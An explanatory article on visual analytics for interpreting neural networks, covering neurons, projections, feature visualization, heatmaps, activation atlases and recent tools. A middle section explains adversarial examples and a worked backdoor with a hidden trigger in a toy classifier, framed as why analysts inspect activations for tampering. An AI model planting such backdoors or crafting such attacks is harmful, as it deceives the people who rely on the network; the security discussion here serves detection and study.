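# Visual analytics for neural network interpretability and security, and why research on network internals has favoured pictures

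## What is visual analytics, and what is there to see inside a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", through a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers used in that arithmetic, adjusting them until the outputs mostly match a set of examples. The finished network may work well without its makers knowing how. One way to find out is visual analytics, in which a computer does part of the analysis and draws the results, and a person explores the drawings interactively. Researchers use it to study what networks have learned and to look for signs that someone has fooled a network or tampered with it.

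One criticism of this work is that the habit of studying networks visually has drawn research towards networks that process photographs and away from those that process sound, sensor readings or internet traffic. Whether this is fair depends partly on what a network contains and on what "visual" means.

### Neurons, layers and activations

The smallest part of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and applies a non-linear function to the sum, as La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*, explain. The weights are what training adjusts, and the result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function replaces negative sums with zero, which gives

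activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that sets how large the weighted sum must be before the neuron responds at all.

As an example, a small classifier looks at pictures of four pixels, arranged in a two-by-two grid, and decides whether the border between light and dark runs vertically or horizontally. Each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The input is a picture with a light left half: 0.9 at top left, 0.2 at top right, 0.8 at bottom left and 0.1 at bottom right.

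These four numbers go to a layer, a group of neurons that share the same inputs and send their activations to the same place. This layer has four neurons, all with b = 0. Neuron A adds the left pixels and subtracts the right ones to get 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.4. Neuron B does the reverse, gets −1.4 and outputs 0. Neuron C subtracts the bottom row from the top row and gets 0.2, and neuron D, its reverse, outputs 0. The layer's activation vector for this picture is (1.4, 0, 0.2, 0). An output layer then adds A and B to get a score of 1.4 for "vertical", and adds C and D to get a score of 0.2 for "horizontal". A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities of 77% and 23%, so the network's answer is "vertical".

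Real networks stack many such layers, each with hundreds or thousands of neurons. Researchers can record every activation at once, silence or stimulate any neuron and try any input. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* contrasts this freedom with the limits brain scientists face. Interpreting the activations is hard because a trained network comes with no descriptions of its neurons. The vector (1.4, 0, 0.2, 0) makes sense here only because each neuron came with one.

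### Why some layers already look like pictures

In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a neuron takes its inputs from a small patch, say five pixels by five. The network applies the same weights at every position in the image and stores the results in a grid, one activation per position. A high number in the top left corner of the grid comes from something in the top left corner of the photograph. The next layer works on patches of that grid, so the layout survives from layer to layer, though it usually gets coarser. Anyone can print such a grid as a small grey image or lay it over the original photograph. (Researchers usually count the whole grid as one neuron, since every position in it shares the same weights.)

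The weights have a layout too. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the five-by-five block of weights between an early curve-detecting neuron and a later one in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. The strong positive weights lay along the shape of the curve.

Transformers, the design behind current language models, split their input into tokens, which in text are words or parts of words, and keep a separate list of numbers for each token. For each input, a mechanism called attention computes how much each token's list should draw on the lists of other tokens. A word can therefore draw directly on another word hundreds of places earlier, whereas a convolutional neuron draws only on its own patch. Between attention steps, layers of neurons process each token separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to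 mean the units in these layers.

A language model's activations are laid out in the order of the tokens, but the neurons within one token's activation vector are in no meaningful order. Neuron 2,760 is no more related to neuron 2,761 than to any other. Printing the vector as an image would therefore produce something like static, so someone has to choose how to draw it.

### Neurons that resist a label

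The obvious way to make an activation vector readable is to collect the inputs that each neuron responds to most strongly and label the neuron with what they share. Neuron A in the toy classifier would get the label "left side lighter". This works for many neurons in InceptionV1, including the curve detectors.

The InceptionV1 neuron known as 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether it was detecting some property these share, such as shininess or symmetry, Olah and colleagues computed artificial images that make the neuron respond. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things like this is called polysemantic. A high activation could mean a cat or a car, so any single label will be wrong part of the time. Connections between such neurons are also hard to interpret.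 If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, and no one can consider them separately.

Anthropic (2023) reported that one neuron in a small language model was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and concluded that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers moved to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite activation vectors as a few active features out of a large set. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated inputs, was superposition. In this theory, a network with more features to represent than it has neurons spreads the features over overlapping combinations of neurons. But polysemanticity can be observed without establishing that superposition is the cause, and *Superposition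 is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways in which a neuron could be polysemantic without any superposition.

In 2026 several researchers challenged the view that most neurons are hopeless to interpret, including some who had helped to establish it. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic examples, including those in *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute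 to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, so it is polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90% depends on the threshold for what counts as one thing. Tigges and colleagues report that a short written description predicts with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will fire in a passage. However, the comparison is with random text, which makes the test easy, and they still find some genuinely polysemantic neurons. Such neurons are probably much rarer in current language models than most researchers thought in 2023.

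Labels would not solve the problem anyway, because there are so many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons must stay active per token to keep a model's predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The exact figures are provisional, since this is a first post from a little-known group, but even 14,000 labels per token would be too many for a person to read.

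### What visual analytics adds

Visual analytics developed to handle data too large to read, well before researchers applied it to modern neural networks. The standard definition, from *Visual Analytics* (Keim, Andrienko and colleagues, 2008), is that it "combines automated analysis techniques with interactive visualizations" so that people can use very large and complex data sets to understand, reason and make decisions.

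In one of their examples, a plot of raw GPS positions over a long period is an unreadable tangle, so the computer first finds where the traveller stopped and groups nearby stops into frequently visited places. A map then shows where those places are, and bar charts show the hours and weekdays of the visits. From these a person can work out what role each place plays in the traveller's life, which the software could not do alone. The same approach applies to activation vectors, which software groups or condenses before anyone looks at them.

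Keim and colleagues also warn that any way of drawing data favours one interpretation over others, and they recommend letting the user change the picture and look again. In *Knowledge Generation Model for Visual Analytics*, Sacha, Stoffel and colleagues describe what should happen next as three nested loops. In the exploration loop, the analyst filters, zooms, recomputes and notices things. In the verification loop, the analyst turns an observation into a hypothesis and looks for evidence for or against it. In the outermost loop, hypotheses that the analyst trusts enough become knowledge, which suggests new hypotheses.

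Suppose an analyst studying a farm animal classifier plots one layer's activation vectors for 5,000 cow photographs as dots, with similar vectors close together. A small clump sits apart from the rest. The analyst clicks on it and finds that most of its photographs show cows on a beach. Perhaps the layer responds to the background as well as to the animal. To check, the analyst pastes the same cows onto grass and counts how often the network's answer changes. If it changes often, the analyst has evidence that the background affects the answer. If it rarely changes, the clump may be an artifact of the plotting method, or it may reflect a difference in activations that doesn't affect the answer.

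Without the pasting and counting, there would be only a clump. Sacha and colleagues say that a cluster seen in a plot is at first an assumption that someone must validate, and VisMaster's *The Visual Analytics Process* likewise requires an automated analysis to confirm hypotheses that come from visual exploration. Existing tools seem to support confirmation less well than exploration. La Rosa and colleagues reviewed 67 systems for explaining networks and called for more that help users confirm hypotheses and ask "what if", as well as explore. Their review included only systems that let the user interact with the data or the model. By that standard, a heatmap printed in an article, which colours the parts of an input by their supposed influence on the output, is only an ingredient of visual analytics.

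### Adversarial examples and backdoors

Two security problems give analysts a practical reason to look inside a neural network. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make the network get it wrong. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make a car's classifier label it a speed limit sign, even though a driver would still read "stop".

The toy classifier shows how small changes can do this. For pictures like the one above, the "vertical" score leads the "horizontal" score by twice the difference between the bottom left pixel and the top right one: 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.2. Darkening the bottom left pixel by 0.31 and lightening the top right one by 0.31 reverses the answer, but anyone would notice changes that large. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, however, contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that each of them moves the lead by only 0.01 per unit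 of brightness. An attacker who shifts every number by one step on the usual scale of 255, always in the direction that reduces the lead, makes a change too small to see but reduces the lead by about 5.9, nearly five times what is needed. Real networks are not this linear, but the way many tiny effects add up is a large part of why such attacks work. They work even on networks that nobody has tampered with.

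A backdoor does require tampering. It is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the network, and it appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, an office door might open when a camera recognises a member of staff. Suppose whoever supplied the training images added photographs of strangers in green-striped glasses, all labelled as the manager. The door would then work normally, except that it would also open for a stranger wearing those glasses.

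A backdoor in the toy classifier could be a fifth neuron that computes max(0, 20 × top left − 19) and adds three times its activation to the "horizontal" score. If ordinary pictures never exceed 0.95 in that corner, the neuron outputs 0 for all of them, and no accuracy test on ordinary pictures will reveal it. Raising the corner of the example picture from 0.9 to 1.0 increases the neuron's activation from 0 to 1. The "horizontal" score becomes 3.3 against 1.5 for "vertical", so the classifier's answer changes to "horizontal". A backdoor learned in training may not be confined to a single neuron like this. But researchers hope to find backdoors by inspecting activations because the tampering is present in the network even when its behaviour looks normal.

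### Visual input and visual explanation

The word "visual" can describe the data that a network receives or the form in which someone explains the network, and discussions of this field easily confuse the two. A network that identifies birds by their song has no visual input, yet a researcher can explain its answer with a picture, such as a chart of pitch against time with the decisive half-second coloured in. La Rosa and colleagues found that researchers regularly use line, area and bar charts to explain networks that process sequences. Someone can also explain an image network in words. For example, "This neuron responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels" describes one of the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied.

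The claim that research favours the visual could mean that it mostly studies networks that process images or that it mostly presents its results as pictures, and each meaning needs different evidence. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) were describing the inputs when they observed, in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, that most work up to then concerned convolutional networks and image data. The 67 systems in the later survey all present their results visually, because the survey included only systems that do, but many of them explain networks that process text or time series.

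How useful a picture is still depends on the input. Hohman and colleagues cite a definition that requires an explanation to be in terms a person can understand, such as images or text, rather than abstract lists of numbers. When a heatmap over a photograph highlights a dog's ear, the viewer can recognise the ear without help and judge whether the answer should depend on it. When a heatmap highlights seconds 40 to 43 of a vibration recording from a pump, the viewer can see which part is highlighted, but only someone who knows pumps could say whether those three seconds should matter, and even they might not be able to tell from the chart.

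## How are neuron activations turned into pictures?

The simplest picture of a layer is a table with one row for each input and one column for each neuron, with darker cells for higher activations. In *ACTIVIS*, Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) built an interactive tool for Facebook's engineers around such a table, which they call a neuron activation matrix. Most other ways of drawing activations start from the same numbers. Some reduce each input's row to a dot on a plot, some aim to show what a single neuron represents, and the most ambitious connect the neurons in one layer to those in the next.

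### Reading an activation matrix

Suppose that one layer of the farm animal classifier has only three neurons, and that four photographs produce these (invented) activations:

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cow on a beach | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Sheep on grass | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Sheep on a beach | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Neuron 1 is high for both cows and low for both sheep, so it seems to track the animal. Neuron 2 is high for grass and neuron 3 for sand, regardless of the animal. The activation vector for the cow on the beach is closer to the vector for the sheep on the beach (a straight-line distance of 0.81) than to the vector for the other cow (1.07). If the classifier often gets cows on beaches wrong, an analyst could start by investigating this similarity.

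Nobody can read 5,000 rows like this, so a row in ActiVis can also show the average activations for a group of inputs. The choice of group strongly affects which patterns are visible. Averaging by animal gives (0.85, 0.45, 0.5) for cows and (0.05, 0.5, 0.4) for sheep, so neurons 2 and 3 seem to barely distinguish them. Averaging by setting gives (0.5, 0.85, 0.05) for grass and (0.4, 0.1, 0.85) for beach, which makes the effect of the background obvious. Kahng and colleagues therefore let users define groups by almost any property, such as the correct label, the predicted label, a word in the text or a numerical condition like "age over 20". Users can also sort the columns by their activation for one group, which puts the neurons that respond most strongly to it side by side.

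In the main scenario in *ACTIVIS*, a user has trained a network to sort questions into six categories. The averaged rows for the categories look quite distinct, but a scatter plot of individual questions shows that the categories overlap. Many questions about numbers are wrongly labelled "description", and these often begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" The user groups all the "What is" questions, sees no pattern in the group's row and suspects that the network has not learned to tell such questions apart.

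The suspicion is reasonable, but the row is weak evidence for it. If a group mixes several kinds of question, its average row could show no pattern even if the network separated them perfectly, just as averaging by animal hid the grass and the sand. Training a new network on longer runs of words, as the user goes on to do, is a better test.

Kahng and colleagues designed ActiVis for text and numerical data as well as photographs, because Facebook's networks used all of these. A matrix needs only activation vectors, so it works for any input. Convolutional networks require an extra step, since each neuron produces a grid of activations for a photograph and the matrix has room for only one number. For a neuron that responds to dogs' ears, the highest value in the grid records how strongly an ear appears anywhere in the photograph, while the average depends more on how much of the photograph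 contains ears.

### Reducing each row to a dot

A row of 1,000 activations is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A projection gives each of these points a position on a flat page, which unavoidably distorts some of the distances between them. For example, at most three points on a page can all be the same distance from one another, but in 1,000 dimensions 1,001 points can. The common projection methods differ mainly in which distances they distort.

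Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and uses the two as axes. For the four photographs above, the first axis is almost exactly neuron 2 minus neuron 3. It separates grass from sand and accounts for 65% of the variance. The second axis is almost exactly neuron 1, which separates cows from sheep, and accounts for nearly all the rest.

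This plot loses almost nothing, but plots of real layers usually lose more. Two axes may cover only a small part of the variation, and groups that differ mainly along the twentieth axis will overlap. PCA can draw distant points close together, but it never draws close points far apart, so any gap in the plot also exists in the layer.

That guarantee doesn't hold for t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which produces many of the plots with well-separated clusters. It first turns the distances from each point to all the others into probabilities, giving near neighbours high values. It then scatters dots on a page and moves them until the probabilities computed from their positions match the original ones as closely as possible. The method is good at keeping close neighbours together, which is often what an analyst wants to see.

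The sizes of the islands mean little, because t-SNE adjusts the scale on which it measures distance around each point. It uses a larger scale where points are sparse and a smaller one where they are crowded, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours (a setting called the perplexity). If 200 photographs of sheep have nearly identical activation vectors and the vectors for 200 photographs of dogs are ten times as spread out, t-SNE will tend to draw two islands of similar size. A viewer could then wrongly conclude that the layer's activations vary as little across the dogs as across the sheep.

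Another reason distances between clusters are unreliable is that the method heavily penalises separating close neighbours, but hardly penalises drawing two distant groups five centimetres apart instead of fifteen. If the cow cluster is nearer to the horse cluster than to the tractor cluster, that may reflect how the layer represents them, or it may only reflect where the dots started. Different starting positions and perplexities can produce different arrangements.

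UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each point to its nearest neighbours, then computes a flat layout that keeps linked points together and pushes the others apart. Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) chose it for *SUMMIT* because they considered it better than t-SNE at preserving the overall arrangement. It still distorts some distances, and its results depend on settings and chance. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) warns that apparent clusters and densities in t-SNE and UMAP plots can be artefacts of the projection. An analyst can check an apparent cluster by measuring distances in the original space.

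### Finding what one neuron responds to

To interpret a column of the matrix, a researcher can sort it and look at the inputs with the highest activations. Articles often show the top nine images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) explain in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* how this can mislead. If all nine images show a bird on a branch, the neuron may respond to the bird or to the branch. If the neuron responds to several kinds of thing, all nine images may show only one kind. The collection may also lack the image needed to tell these possibilities apart.

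Activation maximisation, which Erhan, Bengio and others introduced in 2009, computes an image from scratch instead of searching a collection of images. Unlike training, it keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image's pixels to increase a neuron's activation.

Neuron A in the four-pixel classifier, which adds the left pixels and subtracts the right ones, is an easy case. The program starts with a nearly uniform grey picture whose left pixels are 0.6 and right pixels 0.5, so the activation is 0.2. To increase the activation, it makes each left pixel lighter by 0.1 and each right pixel darker by 0.1, which brings the activation to 0.6. After five such steps in total, the left half is white, the right half is black and the activation is 2, the highest possible. A viewer could guess from the finished picture what neuron A does.

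For real networks, the program looks for the image x* that gives the highest value of a neuron's activation a(x) minus a penalty R(x) on unnatural images:

x* = argmax [a(x) − R(x)]

It gets there by repeating a small step:

new x = x + ε₁ · ∂a/∂x − ε₂ · ∂R/∂x

For each pixel, the derivative ∂a/∂x measures how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly lighter. The derivative ∂R/∂x measures this rate for the penalty, and ε₁ and ε₂ set the step sizes.

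Without the penalty, the result is usually noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that looks like nothing recognisable, but CaffeNet, an early image classifier, labels it "bell pepper". As with adversarial examples, tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a high activation, and a program designed only to raise the activation will find them. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) trace part of the noise to layers that skip or merge neighbouring positions, though they say they do not fully understand it.

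A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. An image of one uniform colour scores zero and a fine black and white checkerboard scores as high as possible, so the penalty suppresses speckle. It also discourages sharp edges, which a neuron might respond to. Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before every step, so that only patterns that survive these small changes can build up. The strongest approach restricts the search to images that a second network, trained to generate realistic pictures, can produce.

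*Feature Visualization* arranges these options on a scale from unrestricted optimisation to real photographs. Images nearer the photographic end are easier to recognise, but it is harder to tell where their details come from. If a second network generates a convincing volcano, the crater may come from the network under study or from what the second network learned about volcanoes. Probably no setting avoids both problems, since some assumption about what images look like has to come from outside the neuron.

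Using real and computed images together helps show what a neuron responds to. *Feature Visualization* describes a neuron in InceptionV1 whose computed image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the program had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded mostly to fur. The real photographs that activated it broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

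The method is still in use and still has trouble with noise. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that existing techniques tend to fill images with repeated fragments when applied to large modern networks. Their program makes the activations throughout several layers resemble those that real images produce, instead of pushing one activation as high as possible. It also gives less weight to activations that don't contribute to the neuron, such as those for the grass that often surrounds a bird's beak. The results are easier to recognise, although the method still fails on complex spatial arrangements. On the scale above, VITAL is close to the real photographs because it copies its statistics from them.

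Researchers have also visualised combinations of neurons. *SALVE* (2025) generates images that maximise the activation of a sparse autoencoder's features, penalising total variation and extreme pixel values. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) generates images that maximise the summed activation of all the neurons that contributed to a particular prediction.

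### Heatmaps and concept scores

Activation maximisation describes a neuron in general. A heatmap concerns one photograph and one answer. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, builds its heatmap from the grids of activations in a late convolutional layer. It first gives every neuron k a weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)

Here y is the network's score for the class in question, such as "cow", and Aₖ(i,j) is the activation of neuron k at row i and column j of its grid. The derivative is how fast the score would rise if that activation rose slightly. Averaging it over all Z positions gives one number for how much the neuron supports the answer "cow". The heatmap then combines the grids:

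heatmap(i,j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i,j))

At each position, the sum adds the activations of all the neurons, each multiplied by its weight. A position scores high if neurons that support "cow" are active there. The max(0, …) discards positions where the evidence is, on balance, against "cow".

For example, a layer might have two neurons, each with a two-by-two grid of activations. Neuron 1 has activations of 3 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row, with a weight of 0.5. Neuron 2 has 0 and 2 in the top row and 0 and 4 in the bottom row, with a weight of −0.25. The weighted sums are 1.5 and −0.5 in the top row and 0.5 and −1 in the bottom row. The heatmap replaces negative sums with zero, which leaves 1.5 and 0 in the top row and 0.5 and 0 in the bottom row. The software stretches this grid to the size of the photograph and colours the top left corner most strongly.

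Grad-CAM heatmaps look like soft blobs because they are stretched to the size of the photograph from a late layer's grid, which may be only seven by seven. In a photograph of a cow, the blob can show that the head mattered but not whether it was the ear or the eye. Averaging each neuron's influence across the photograph also loses information. If a neuron supports "cow" in one part and counts against it in another, its weight may be close to zero, so it contributes little to the heatmap. How sensible a heatmap looks also doesn't show whether it is faithful to the network's computation.

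Someone still has to look at the coloured region and say what is in it. Network Dissection, published by Bau, Zhou and colleagues in 2017, automates the naming of neurons. It uses a large collection of images in which people have marked which pixels belong to concepts such as "dog", "red" or "striped". For each neuron, the program finds the activation level that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. It stretches the neuron's grid to the size of each image and marks the pixels above that level. The score for a concept is the overlap between the neuron's pixels and the concept's pixels:

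score = (pixels in both) / (pixels in either)

The program counts pixels across the whole collection. If a neuron marks 100,000 pixels, "dog" covers 150,000 and the two share 60,000, the score is 60,000 / 190,000, or about 0.32. The neuron is named after the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

This was an important step because it replaced a person's impression of nine photographs with a number that others can check. But 0.04 is a low threshold, and a neuron that passes it as a "dog detector" may leave most dog pixels unmarked. The method also finds only concepts that someone has labelled. If nobody had labelled curves, a curve detector would fail or get a misleading name. Despite these limits, the scores helped with a question that pictures alone had left open, which was whether single neurons are more meaningful than random combinations of neurons. An earlier study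 had found that the two seemed equally meaningful, but *Feature Visualization* reports that Bau, Zhou and colleagues found single neurons were interpretable more often.

### Maps and graphs of whole networks

InceptionV1 has thousands of neurons, so a gallery with one picture per neuron would be hard to take in and wouldn't show how neurons act together. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues compare neurons to letters of the alphabet, which reveal less about English on their own than the combinations that often occur in words. Their activation atlas maps the combinations of neuron activations that occur in practice.

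To build an activation atlas, researchers ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activation vector at one randomly chosen position in each. In the layers they studied, each vector might have 512 numbers. They used UMAP to arrange the vectors in two dimensions, then divided the layout into a grid and averaged the vectors in each cell. For each average, they used a variant of activation maximisation to search for an image whose activations point in the same direction. Finally, they labelled each cell with the class that its average activations most support.

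The result looks like a large mosaic. In a middle layer of InceptionV1, animal heads fill the top left corner. Below them are fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet on different kinds of ground, then bare ground, and then beaches and water. Across atlases for successive layers, vague regions split into more specific ones. Sand and water are separate in a middle layer, but a later layer has a cell that combines them and supports the class "sandbar". Carter and colleagues used what they saw in the atlas to make patches that fooled the classifier.

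An atlas has the problems of both methods it combines. Carter and colleagues point out that a path that looks smooth on the map, say from one person to a crowd, may take a quite different course through the original space. The cells are also partly arbitrary, because each one averages the vectors that UMAP placed side by side, and a coarser or finer grid can hide or reveal features. They tried grouping the vectors in the original space instead, which would have avoided this, but found the resulting images "subjectively worse and less interpretable". They therefore chose the method partly for how its pictures looked, which may be sensible for a tool that people explore by eye.

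An atlas also leaves out the connections between layers. *SUMMIT* (Hohman et al.) draws these connections as a graph for each of InceptionV1's 1,000 classes. Each node is a neuron, and each line shows a strong influence of one neuron on another in the next layer.

The nodes and lines both come from counts over the training photographs. For each photograph of a white wolf, for example, the program takes the highest activation in each neuron's grid, scales these values so that they add up to 100% within the layer, and picks neurons from the highest value down until they account for 3%. A neuron's importance for "white wolf" is the number of photographs for which the program picked it. The lines depend on the input to each convolutional neuron, which is a sum of contributions, one from each neuron in the previous layer. For each photograph, the program records the five neurons in that previous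 layer whose contributions have the highest peaks. A line's weight is the number of photographs in which the earlier neuron was among these five.

The complete graph has a few thousand nodes and a few hundred thousand lines, far too many to draw. Summit trims it with Personalized PageRank, a relative of Google's method for ranking web pages. Personalized PageRank models a walker that moves from neuron to neuron, with a preference for heavier lines, and occasionally jumps to a neuron chosen in proportion to its importance for white wolves. Summit scores each neuron by how often the walker visits it and keeps the top few in each layer. It draws each of these neurons as the image that activation maximisation produces for it, so a user can follow legs and fur in early layers up to faces and bodies in later ones.

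The best-known example is the tench, a yellow-brown fish. InceptionV1 classifies it accurately, but the graph for "tench" contains a neuron for hands holding a fish, with lines from neurons for scales, fish and people. This is probably because people often photograph a tench just after catching it. Discoveries like this justify such tools, because accuracy figures would not have revealed the role of hands and researchers would probably not have thought to look for it.

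But Hohman and colleagues overstate their evidence when they say that the prediction depends on this feature. The graph shows that the neuron is often highly active for tench photographs and receives strong contributions from certain other neurons. Only an experiment, such as removing the hands from the photographs, could show whether the prediction would change. Summit also keeps only the largest positive contributions, so a neuron that suppresses another will never appear as an influence on it.

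NeuroCartography, a system from 2021, addresses another source of clutter, the many neurons that detect nearly the same thing. It groups two neurons if many of the same photographs activate both strongly and if both are active in the same parts of those photographs. The second condition separates neurons for cars from neurons for roads, because cars and roads tend to appear together but in different places. The system then draws a graph of the groups, in which a user can activate one concept, such as "dog face", and see which groups in later layers respond. A separate map places neurons close together if the same photographs often activate them. On that map, neurons that respond to watermarks form an isolated cluster, presumably because watermarks occur on photographs of anything. Since each neuron can belong to only one group, the system cannot properly group a polysemantic neuron such as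 the one for cats and cars.

### Recent tools

Current tools mostly combine these techniques and try to correct their known faults. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) offers three linked views of any layer in an image network. The first is a UMAP scatter plot in which each dot is a photograph. To guard against distortion, the software finds clusters in the original space and draws their outlines over the dots. The outlines can show that a stray dot belongs to a group on the other side of the plot.

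The second view compares every pair of photographs by their most active neurons, without projection. It takes the set of most active neurons for each photograph, then divides the number of neurons the two sets share by the number in at least one set. If each photograph has ten such neurons and the pair shares six, the similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. The third view is an activation matrix with neurons as rows rather than columns. The software puts the neurons that best separate the classes at the top.

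In one case, 50 photographs labelled "tiger cat" formed two clusters in the later layers of an image classifier, and one cluster consisted of tigers that had been mislabelled. The finding is convincing because anyone can check it by looking at the photographs. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues could delete 74% of the neurons from the bottom of the sorted matrix without reducing the network's performance. Doing so made the network about 12% faster on an ordinary processor.

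Their test with nine graduate students is less persuasive. When the students were asked to find neurons that did not help with the classification, all nine picked from the bottom half of the matrix, and deleting their choices left performance unchanged. But the software had already sorted the neurons by usefulness, and if most of the bottom 74% were dispensable, almost any choice from the bottom half would have been safe. The students' choices varied widely when they had to find the layer responsible for a confusing photograph, where the sorting did not reveal the answer. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues conclude that the tool points to a range of possible regions rather than an exact fault, which seems right. They also say that the views become crowded beyond about 100 photographs per class and work best for layers whose activations form image-like grids, which rules out most of a transformer.

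HOLE has no such restriction, because it uses only the distances between activation vectors. It treats each vector as a point and joins any two points that are closer together than a threshold, which rises from zero. At first every point is its own cluster, but as the threshold rises, the clusters merge until one contains every point. HOLE records the threshold at which each merger happens, a technique known as persistent homology. One view shows the clusters as coloured streams that merge as the threshold rises. Another is a PCA scatter plot, in which the positions of the dots come from the projection but the outlines around the clusters come from the original space. A third shows the distances between all pairs of points as a heatmap next to a tree of the mergers.

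Athreya and Rosen acknowledge that, in the form they use, this amounts to single-linkage clustering, a much older method. A well-known weakness of that method is that a thin chain of points between two large groups can join them into one cluster. Their main additions are the linked views and two scores for comparing layers. Purity is the share of points whose class is the most common one in their cluster. Homogeneity is low when classes are scattered over many clusters. To calculate it, the program finds the largest number of points from each class that fall in a single cluster, adds these numbers, and divides by the total number of points.

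One test of HOLE used a vision transformer and 200 small photographs from ten classes. In the early and middle layers, homogeneity was about 0.05, the lowest possible value, because nearly every photograph formed its own cluster. Purity was above 0.95, but a cluster of one photograph is always pure. Homogeneity then jumped to 0.77 in layer 10 and 0.87 in layer 11. By this measure, the network separates the classes only at the very end, which is useful to know when choosing a layer to reuse for another task.

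Athreya and Rosen also stored the network's weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory. Accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%, but homogeneity in layer 10 fell from 0.71 to 0.61, and they argue that this reveals damage that the accuracy figure doesn't show. They may be right, but the unmodified network scores 0.71 here and 0.77 in the comparison of layers, so the measure itself seems to vary by more than half the size of that drop. The program also uses the correct labels to choose the threshold at which it reports the scores, so the clusters are not quite as independent of the labels as the pictures suggest.

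The same views work for text. Athreya and Rosen applied HOLE to a version of the language model BERT that marks the names of people, organisations and places in news articles. In the last layer, the tokens formed fairly compact clusters by type of name, apart from the ordinary words. The program needed no changes to handle the text, but the sample was small, at most 75 tokens per layer.

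## Why did research on network internals come to rely on pictures?

Most of the methods described so far began as ways to study networks that classify photographs, even though an activation matrix works for any kind of input and HOLE needed no changes to handle text. Five reasons seem to explain this. Researchers gave some of them in print at the time, and the others are inferences from what they studied and where they published.

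### People can read inputs but not activations

To understand what a vector such as (1.4, 0, 0.2, 0) stands for, people have to connect it to something familiar. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes activation vectors as "unitless numbers" that people cannot readily interpret. It addresses this by connecting the hidden layers, those between the input and the output, back to the input.

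Each first-layer neuron has one weight per pixel, so its weights can easily be printed as a small image. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues noted in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) that researchers did this routinely but had done little to interpret later layers. The weights in those layers apply to other neurons' activations, so they don't correspond directly to pixels. Activation maximisation got around this by searching for an input that maximises a neuron's activation, which can be read like any other input. Erhan and colleagues wrote that their techniques "suppose that the input patterns can be displayed and are meaningful for humans", and they tested them only on images.

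Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced activations back to the input in another way. To examine one activation, they set all the others in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, layer by layer, until they reached pixels. Some of these operations lose information. Pooling, for example, keeps only the highest activation in each small region, so their program recorded the position of each highest value when the network ran forwards and put values back in those positions when it ran in reverse. The result resembles a small piece of the original photograph, in which the parts that contributed most to the activation stand out.

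In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) say that others could extend their method to language or graphs, provided there is a way to find an input that reproduces a given activation. The same condition applied to the work of Erhan and colleagues a decade earlier.

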